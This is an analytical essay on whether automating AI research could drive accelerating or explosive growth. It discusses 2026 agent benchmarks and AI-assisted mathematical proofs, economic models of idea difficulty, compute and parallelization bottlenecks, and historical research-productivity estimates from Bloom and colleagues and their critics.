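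AI agents seem much less capable in everyday research. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a horizon roughly a tenth as long as METR's longest. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding for the systems that run OpenAI's models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Some of the gap may reflect real tasks that nobody could have finished. But METR also found that models were weak on its own more open-ended tests. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

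There is also some evidence that easy discoveries are not running out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't examine the basis for these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence used in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A fast series of new models, each making its own jump, could also produce a similar overall trend.

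### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Early in 2026, mathematics seemed to fit the apple-picking picture closely. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" left by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had solved about 50 of these with AI's help, and about 600 remained. Tao compared the tools to machines in a mountain range that can jump two metres. They clear the lowest walls but leave no footholds for anyone trying to climb a higher one. He thought "a few more" problems might be solved with the next big advance in models.

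The problems solved that autumn were much harder. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991 and implies two other central conjectures of analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November, as did AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In a post titled *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result the most important of the year in his field.

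Generations of specialists had tried these problems, so AI's reach in mathematics clearly rose within a year, and in some areas it now exceeds human reach. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This is consistent with a model in which problems come within reach of a whole generation of AI at once, though one company may simply have hurried to publish because the other had. But two points in time, early 2026 and that autumn, can't show whether reach rises with every generation, or by how much. Companies also announce only the problems their models solve, and there is no count for the autumn to compare with Tao's 50 out of about 650.

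AI may owe some of its harder discoveries to human ideas. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up a method after hearing about his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea brought the problem within AI's reach, which is one of the ways Cunningham and Shetty expect people and AI to help each other.

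According to the same article, the proof took about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. In the apple-picking model, nearly all of those agents would be wasted, because an idea is either within reach or not. A gradual limit might be more realistic. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Which ideas are within reach then depends on the amount of labour as well as the generation of the model. But if each step up in difficulty makes success ten times less likely, each step takes ten times as many agents.

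Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, though. A computer can check a proof, so a model that fails thousands of times needs to succeed only once. Automatic checking also makes it easier to train models on mathematics. An AI researcher has to judge noisy experiments, and the models in Epoch's test counted noise as success. Mathematicians had also stated the famous problems and agreed on what would count as a solution, whereas deciding what to work on is a large part of research.

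A hard discovery in mathematics also needn't be valuable for software. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a proof, found by an internal Anthropic model, that overturns two long-standing assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. For one of these problems, the number of steps now grows as n^1.9992 instead of n². With a billion inputs, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The result is deep, but it would hardly change A.

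Parts of AI research resemble mathematics in having a clear target and quick feedback. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where trying an idea is cheap. They expect it to struggle with pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, because testing whether a change works at full scale costs so much. Trying 10,000 new pretraining methods could require 10,000 training runs, while a proof checker can check that many attempted proofs cheaply.

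## What adds to the pool of ideas and what slows the search

The price of a training run limits how many ideas AI researchers can test, however good the untested ones are. But discoveries can make untested ideas better. Faster chips, for example, have made training methods practical that would once have taken decades to run. A model in which researchers draw freely from one fixed pool of ideas leaves out both the price of testing, which slows research, and the improvement of untested ideas, which speeds it up.

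### Whether the pool is fixed

Jones keeps the distribution fixed by treating earlier inventions as ingredients of later ones. He considers this plausible "at some philosophical level", because past, present and future technologies can all be seen as one set of recipes. In his view, people who picture the distribution moving outward are thinking about the order in which ideas are discovered.

This defence works only if recipes with late ingredients are no better on average than recipes with early ones. This holds in Jones's model because the quality of every recipe is an independent draw from the same distribution. If late ingredients make better recipes, the recipes within reach improve over time even though the full set never changes. The pace of research depends on the recipes within reach, so a forecast would have to treat the pool as changing.

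Jones notes that his model could easily include an outward shift, as Kortum's paper does. A Pareto pool shows what difference it makes. Suppose discoveries multiply the quality of every undiscovered idea by s. The chance that a draw beats the frontier is then (A/s)^(−α) instead of A^(−α). If s rises as A^δ, the chance falls as A^(−α(1−δ)), and idea difficulty becomes

β = α(1 − δ)

If α is 3, β is 3 when the pool is fixed, 1.5 when δ is 0.5, and 0 when the pool improves as fast as the frontier. With the same α, a δ of 0.93 gives the β of about 0.2 that Jones reports for computer chips. An outward shift could therefore explain that figure without the extremely thick tail that a fixed pool would require.

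A shift should also affect how often researchers set records. In a fixed pool, the chance that a draw sets a record falls to one in a million after a million draws. If every draw came from a pool 0.1% better than the last, with α still at 3, the chance would stop falling at about 1 in 330. The rise in American patents is not good evidence of such a shift, though, because with a Pareto tail, a shift that raised patenting should also have made growth faster.

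### Spillovers between fields

Discoveries in one field can also improve the pool of ideas in another. Davidson and colleagues model these spillovers in a network of research sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

In the simplest case there are two sectors, with technology levels A and B and a fixed number of researchers in each:

growth rate of A = c₁ A^(−β₁) B^u

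growth rate of B = c₂ B^(−β₂) A^v

A 1% rise in B speeds up research on A by u%, and a 1% rise in A speeds up research on B by v%. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the idea difficulties, uv > β₁β₂.

To see why, let a and b be the growth rates of A and B. The growth rate a rises when the help from B outweighs the growing difficulty of A's own ideas, which means ub > β₁a. Likewise, b rises when va > β₂b. Both can rise at once only if b/a lies between β₁/u and v/β₂, and that range exists only if uv > β₁β₂. If b/a is above the range, a rises and b falls, and if it is below, a falls and b rises, so the ratio moves into the range by itself.

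Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 0.5, u is 1.5 and v is 0.8. The product of the spillovers, 1.2, is greater than the product of the difficulties, 1, so growth accelerates, although neither sector could accelerate alone. The acceleration may be hard to notice at first. If A grows by 3% a year and B by 4.5%, a year later A is growing by 3.02% and B by 4.51%. If v were zero, no value of u could cause an explosion, because nothing would spill over from A to B.

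These spillovers change the distribution of ideas. Automation also links fields in another way, because better chips run more AI researchers and so increase the number of draws in every field where those researchers work.

### How little automation could be enough

For a whole economy, where higher output also pays for more research, Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth takes surprisingly little automation:

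| Where AI does research | Automation needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware | 17% |
| Hardware alone | 20% |
| Software alone | close to the threshold even when complete |

A simplified version, worked out here with λ at 1, reproduces the pattern. Suppose AI labour grows by 10% a year and AI does 20% of hardware research, so hardware research effort grows by 2% a year. With β at 0.2, that is enough to improve chips by 10% a year, which keeps AI labour growing by 10%. Any further automation makes growth accelerate. Software has a β of about 1 here, so AI must do all of the software research to keep growth steady.

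Each sector contributes the automated share of its research divided by its β. Growth explodes if these contributions, plus the contribution from higher output, add up to more than 1. Full automation would contribute about 5 through hardware and 1 through software, so automating one-sixth (17%) of both is enough. The 13% threshold implies that the rest of the economy would contribute roughly 1.7.

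Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years. This isn't a software intelligence explosion, because hardware and the economy keep growing. In the simplified version, the total is about 1.3.

The low thresholds depend heavily on hardware. The sector values of β come from historical studies of research productivity. If the true value for chips were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the hardware threshold would double to 40% and the threshold for all sectors would rise from 13% to about 19%. The model also assumes each β is constant. Its baseline has no bottlenecks, so plentiful AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else that research needs.

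### Tasks that AI can't do

The assumption about bottlenecks matters most when AI does only a small part of the work. In the simplified model, if AI became a million times more productive at tasks that make up 20% of research spending, research effort would rise 16-fold, even though people did the other 80% no faster. If each task depended more strongly on the others, the gain could be as small as 1.6-fold.

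The second figure uses a formula from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) by Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the recipe model). In its central example, the speed of progress is a harmonic mean of the output at each task, an average in which the lowest values count most. Programmers know this relationship as Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest parts of a computer system limit its overall speed.

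Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If the machines that account for the remaining third became infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes or buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The gains grow when machines also take over tasks from people. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of human research tasks would make progress at most four times as fast, while automating 90% would make it up to 225 times as fast. At that point, a further gain in intelligence matters less than automating another task that people still do.

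Benjamin Jones bases the harmonic mean on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and the harmonic mean roughly fits the median field. But the study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. AI may be different because it can take over many kinds of task at once. He expects very large gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design.

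The ceiling on research effort can also rise as AI improves. With the harmonic mean, it is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share halves each time A doubles, the ceiling quadruples, which could support an acceleration for a while. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both raises the amount of AI research per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of human-only tasks, and acceleration needs both effects. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

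Unfinished tasks reduce the number of completed draws from the pool, since nobody learns how good an idea is until someone has fully tested it. If AI lacks skill in choosing which ideas to try, it also draws from a worse distribution than people do.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for present-day AI, with people still doing part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents launched, each point has raised it by about 9%, and that figure seems to be rising. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on AI engineers' reported gains from these tools. Since it assumes people still do part of the work, the threshold could be crossed before research is fully automated.

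### Experiments that need computing power

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model, which takes computing power as well as labour. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, the gain depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Better planning might let researchers skip some experiments and run others at a small scale, but they would still need chips to test the results.

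Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power is fixed, more labour can keep raising research effort when the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when it is below 1. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour, starting from a point where labour and computing power contribute equally.

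| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on this elasticity. If it is above 1, the usual condition, λ > β, applies. If it is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu multiply λ by labour's weight in research, which makes the condition harder to meet. If it is below 1, an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A constant number of human researchers could then also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

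The elasticity estimate of 2.58 is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It reflects that the companies used far more computing power per employee as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages.

The result changes if experiments have to grow with the size of the best models. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research computing power divided by the computing power used to train a frontier model. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even relative to wages. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

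Frontier models wouldn't need more computing power during a software intelligence explosion, since hardware is fixed by definition. The number of near-frontier experiments would stay constant, because better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier model equally more efficient. The two estimates differ on whether a growing workforce could make progress with the same number of experiments.

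Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate reflects little more than changes in headcount. The first estimate drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different measure of computing costs. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 falls below the threshold that the original estimate exceeds. Chan and colleagues call the overall evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed.

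Small experiments could get around part of the problem. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is just as informative, researchers can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. But this is a one-time gain, and in Whitfill and Wu's model it doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from ever smaller tests. Scarce computing power limits how many ideas researchers can draw from the pool, but it doesn't change the distribution of ideas in it.

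### Limits to parallel work

Even with plenty of chips, researchers could get in each other's way. The duplication parameter, λ, covers part of this, but a constant λ implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

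Duplication can produce a similar ceiling. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would try about 95 different ideas, a thousand would try about 632, and ten thousand would try almost all 1,000, leaving almost nothing for a hundred thousand to add. λ is close to 1 for the smallest group and close to zero for the largest, so a value measured on human teams may not hold for a much larger AI workforce.

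Trammell proposes that usable research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it improves slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth keep accelerating.

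Suppose usable labour can grow only as A^w, with w below the labour exponent m. Progress then accelerates only if λw > β. Nobody has measured w, but with Chan and colleagues' values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, it would have to be above 0.72. If w is 0.8, each doubling of A takes 93% as long as the last, compared with 76% when labour is fully usable and m is 1. If w is 0.7, progress slows down.

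AI researchers can share code, experiment logs and context without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Copies that propose the same idea make only one useful draw from the pool between them, so their similarity also limits how many useful draws can take place at once.

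### Delays between rounds

A better AI system speeds up research only after someone has trained and deployed it. Ord compares this delay to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before each increase.

An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord expects the fastest improvement loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stay the same. For example, a system that keeps redesigning its software tools is still running the same model.

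Suppose each round raises A by half, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter, infinitely many would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, the first eight take 25 months, and from then on A grows by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year. That is far faster than at the start, but the growth rate no longer rises. It could rise again only if each round raised A by more, perhaps because a larger workforce fitted more draws into each month.

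Even if rounds can keep shrinking without a floor, A may not become infinite by a finite date. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on grows without limit, however much A improves in each round.

Delays slow the rate at which researchers draw ideas from the pool. They matter because each round needs the AI system that the previous round produced. If every draw were independent and the same researchers could make all of them at once, delays wouldn't matter much.

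### Scarce experiments can look like scarce ideas

Suppose AI research draws from a Pareto pool with α at 0.5, each draw takes one experiment, and the available chips allow a fixed number of experiments a year. When A quadruples, the chance that an experiment beats the record halves, and so does the growth rate. The number of AI researchers also quadruples, so research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls to an eighth of its earlier level. An estimate of β based on this measure would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. With λ at 1, r would then appear to be 0.67 instead of the 2 implied by the pool alone.

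The forecast of a slowdown would be right as long as chips stayed scarce, but for the wrong reason. The pool would still be rich enough for progress to accelerate if more chips allowed more draws from it. If the pool really had a β of 1.5, more chips would speed up progress for a while, but it wouldn't accelerate once the number of chips stopped growing.

Counting successes per experiment as well as per researcher would help distinguish these cases. Adding researchers while keeping the number of chips fixed would also help, since extra researchers achieve little if experiments are the bottleneck. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up nanoGPT training, for the same amount of time. Because all the groups would start from the same frontier, the test could show where additional agents begin to repeat each other's work, separately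 from how much harder ideas become to find over years of progress.

Historical data can also lead to overestimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in computing power. An estimate that credits all of that progress to researchers will be higher than the r that applies if the workforce grows but the supply of chips does not.

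## Evidence on research productivity in other fields

Growth economists have measured how quickly ideas get harder to find in fields with much longer records than AI. The best-known estimates come from Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress with research effort in computer chips, farming, medicine, hundreds of companies and the whole American economy. They found that research productivity fell in almost every case. But their figures imply values of β, the idea difficulty, from −0.9 for one measure of cotton research to 7.2 for one measure of corn research. Some values in that range would lead to explosive growth, and others to growth that quickly fades.

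### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it. Many growth models assume this ratio stays constant, so that a team of fixed size could sustain exponential growth forever.

These studies usually measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, gives an example: a budget of $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 buys 1,000 "effective researchers", and so does a budget of $80 million when they earn $80,000. Since the budget also covers equipment, an experiment that becomes more expensive relative to wages counts as extra researchers. A fall in measured productivity could therefore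 come from scarcer ideas or from more expensive experiments.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Because the growth rate held steady, research productivity fell 18-fold. The fall is 8-fold if they weight each budget by the share of the company's patents that are for semiconductors, and 347-fold if they count only Intel, which was tiny in 1971.

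American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds grew between 6-fold and 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop. When research on pests and weeds is included, the increases are smaller, and research productivity for cotton rose, which is why cotton's β is negative.

Progress in the economy as a whole is measured by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. Its growth has slowed by less than half since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

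| | Increase in effective researchers | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
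| Listed companies, by sales, over three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The company figures are the weakest evidence, because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and because Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a company shrank. Relaxing this exclusion made little difference to the result.

Medicine has no β in the table because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured progress in years of life saved. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

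### Why chips have such a low β

If λ is 1, β is the percentage by which research productivity falls when A rises by 1%. For chips, a fall of 6.8% a year divided by growth of 35% a year gives 0.2. For the economy, a fall of 5.3% divided by growth of about 1.5% gives 3.4 before rounding. (Jones's later figure, used in earlier sections, is about 3.)

Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy, but it fell much less per doubling, because chips improved far more. The 18-fold fall in chips is spread over about 21 doublings of density, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. The economy's productivity only tripled, which is 1.6 doublings, so the 41-fold fall in its research productivity is a factor of more than ten per doubling. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew so quickly because better chips are useful almost everywhere,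 which made it worth paying for ever more researchers.

These values assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, β falls to about 0.15 for chips and 2.6 for the economy. The ratio of λ to β, r, hardly changes, staying at about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy, because a record of steady growth determines only this ratio, not the separate values of λ and β.

β also depends on the unit. Halving the width of a transistor quadruples the number that fit on a chip, so if A measured how narrow transistors are, β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. For a chip in a research loop, the relevant unit is how much AI labour it can run, which may not rise in step with density.

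### The estimates as tail exponents

In Kortum's model, β is the exponent of a Pareto tail. The economy's exponent of 3.4 means that ideas twice as good are about 11 times rarer, and that half of all new records beat the old one by at least 23%. Corn's exponent of 7.2 means that ideas twice as good are 147 times rarer, and that half of all new records beat the old one by at least 10%. Both exponents are plausible for a research field.

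An exponent of 0.2 does not fit the history of chip progress, because records from a tail that thick would be few and enormous. If the total number of draws rose 18-fold, as research effort did, the expected number of new records would be only the natural logarithm of 18, or about three. Four decades of progress would have come in about three huge jumps, but chips actually improved in small, regular steps.

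A more natural explanation is that a chip has many parts that researchers can improve separately. Suppose density is the product of 15 components, each with its own Pareto pool with an exponent of 3, and researchers divide their time evenly among them. Eight times as many draws would then double every component, which raises density by a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000. β is the exponent divided by the number of components, here 3/15, or 0.2. An 18-fold increase in draws would give about 43 records in 43 years, half of them improvements of less than 26%, which is much closer to what happened.

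The number 15 was chosen to fit, and nobody has counted the components of a chip in this way. But the calculation shows how a low β can arise from ordinary, thin-tailed pools. The efficiency of AI software may also be a product of many parts, such as the training data, the optimizer and the code that runs on the graphics chip. If so, its β could be low even though each part is getting steadily harder to improve. This would require the gains to multiply, but improving one part often makes an improvement to another redundant.

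### Automated versions of these fields

Suppose AI multiplies a field's research labour by 1,000, and the labour then stays at that level. If λ is 1, progress becomes 1,000 times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its original pace once A^β has risen 1,000-fold.

| | β | Labour needed to keep up the pace each time A doubles | Total rise in A before the old pace returns |
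|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 7.2 | 147 times | 2.6-fold |
| US economy | 3.4 | 11 times | 7.6-fold |
| Listed companies, by sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 530-fold |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 10^15-fold |

For the economy, the 7.6-fold rise would take about 20 years, compared with 135 years at today's growth rate. The figure for chips is impossible because the transistors would be far smaller than atoms, so β would have to rise above 0.2 long before then.

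Progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump in any of these cases, because the workforce stops growing. It would accelerate only if the field's output increased the field's own research labour. Corn research has no such feedback loop, whatever its β, because higher corn yields don't make it possible to run more AI researchers. Chip research does have one, since better chips can run more of them. With r at about 5, fully automated chip research would be far above the threshold, ignoring the delays in designing chips and building factories.

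A field with a low r can still progress very quickly if its AI labour grows for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the American economy, which makes r about 0.3. If research labour then grows fivefold a year for a decade, technology becomes about 50 times better, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

### What counts as an idea

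Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the results depend on an arbitrary definition of an idea as something that raises A by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times more productive, because the number of transistors added each year grew more than a millionfold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between cases. Crop yields and life expectancy have both grown roughly in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measure gains in crop yields in percentages and gains in life expectancy in years.

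In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially. They add that if a field achieves only linear growth while its research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth has become even harder to achieve.

Whether research productivity means each researcher's percentage gain or absolute gain makes no difference for automated research, because the condition for acceleration is the same either way. With β at 0.2, the percentage gain shrinks as A^(−0.2) while the absolute gain rises as A^0.8. Over a millionfold improvement, the percentage gain falls 18-fold and the absolute gain rises 64,000-fold.

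The choice of which research to count as input matters much more. Clancy notes that American agricultural research was roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. Constant absolute gains from constant effort mean a β of 1. Bloom and colleagues get 4.5 or 7.2 for corn because they count only research on corn, which grew. Clancy warns that the real calculation is more complicated than this example, but r for corn could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.

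Guzey and colleagues also challenge the chip result. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the 18-fold rise in researchers to 8-fold. They halve that because semiconductors now have many uses besides computer chips, divide by four in case the best engineers have moved to software, and halve it again in case older companies have become more bureaucratic. On these assumptions, chip ideas would have become twice as easy to find. They call this a hypothetical exercise and don't believe the number of researchers needed has stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone thinks as many researchers of equal quality worked on chip density in 1975 as in 2005.

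An automated chip industry would be above the threshold by any of these estimates. The adjustments lower β from 0.2 to about 0.14, 0.1, zero and then slightly below zero, and the Intel figure raises it only to 0.4.

The estimate for the economy is less reliable. Guzey and colleagues point out that total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Productivity statistics also leave out most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. Clancy adds that a shift in spending towards services has slowed productivity growth for reasons unrelated to technology.

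Mismeasured growth is unlikely to explain the whole decline. For research productivity to have stayed at its 1930s level, true growth today would have to be 41 times the official figure, or tens of percent a year. But β is more sensitive to mismeasurement. If true growth had always been twice the official rate, research productivity would have fallen just as much over twice as many doublings, and β would be 1.7. β would be below 1 only if true growth had been more than about three times the official rate throughout. The true β could also be higher than 3.4. Jones attributes part of American growth to better education and a better allocation of workers and capital, and if the productivity figures include some of that growth, ideas contributed less than they appear to have.

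### Counting patents instead of growth

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth they are supposed to cause. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas separately from growth, using patents. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of every private company with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues described, with research spending tripling while the growth of sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

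Patents per dollar of research rose among companies overall but fell among listed companies, the group in Bloom and colleagues' company data. Much invention has moved to places that the older data covered poorly. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%.

Fort and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in a company's research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48% more. Doubling the spending was therefore associated with about 20% more patents at first and 39% more later. They don't claim that the spending caused the patents, but another factor would have had to grow stronger over the decades to produce this pattern. After accounting for research spending, they found a clear general decline in patenting in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

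The link from patents to growth also held up. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and the relationship was strongest in recent years. But the growth that companies achieved regardless of their own patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now gain less from each other's ideas.

An article in the magazine Asterisk (2025), based on an earlier version of this work, attributes the problem to markets. It cites research showing that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones, and that companies that fall behind are less likely to catch up. A better seed, for example, doesn't raise yields if farmers don't buy it. In the earlier version, the average company's patents per research dollar had risen by 50% since 1977, and breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled.

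All of this depends on whether a patent represents as much progress as it used to. The earlier version also found that the average patent's stock market value had fallen. *Asterisk* interprets this as a weaker reward for equally good technology, but smaller improvements would also lower the value. Breakthrough patents don't show which explanation is right, because a patent's influence on later patents doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

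The steady link between patents and growth doesn't rule out ideas getting harder to find either, because Fort and colleagues compare percentages. A 1% increase is one patent for a company with 100 patents and ten for a company with 1,000. If that increase raises productivity by the same percentage at both companies, each additional patent contributes only a tenth as much at the larger one. The link can therefore hold steady while each new idea raises productivity by a smaller and smaller percentage, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find.

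If research is modeled as random draws, rising patents per research dollar are evidence against Kortum's fixed pool, in which records per researcher must fall whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. They fit better with Jones's model of combined ideas, in which records can keep coming at the same rate while β stays above zero. Science shows a similar contrast between quantity and importance. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. But the share of science Nobel Prizes awarded for discoveries from the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%.

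Markets can't explain much of the decline in research productivity for chips, because transistor density is a physical property that doesn't depend on which company wins customers. They also can't explain any decline before 1977. The economy's research productivity fell 41-fold, but only a factor of 1.7 of that came between the 1980s and the 2000s.

The efficiency of AI software is also a technical measure, so failing markets wouldn't hide progress in it. They would matter for the feedback loop through the wider economy, in which discoveries raise income and that income funds more research. If failing markets keep ideas from producing growth, automated researchers could make many discoveries that add little to the income available for the next round.

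### Causes other than a depleted pool

Research productivity can fall even if good ideas are as common as ever, because human researchers need longer training as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and Fort both cite work by Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors get their first patent later in life and work in larger teams than they used to. An AI system's knowledge can be copied in moments, so this burden should be much lighter for automated research.

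The average quality of researchers may also have declined. If a field hires its best people first, each expansion brings in weaker ones. Bloom and colleagues adjust for this by weighting researchers by pay, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay reflects ability well enough. Adding copies of one AI model would not lower average quality, because the copies are equally able. To the extent that training and talent explain the decline in research productivity, historical estimates of β are too high for AI.

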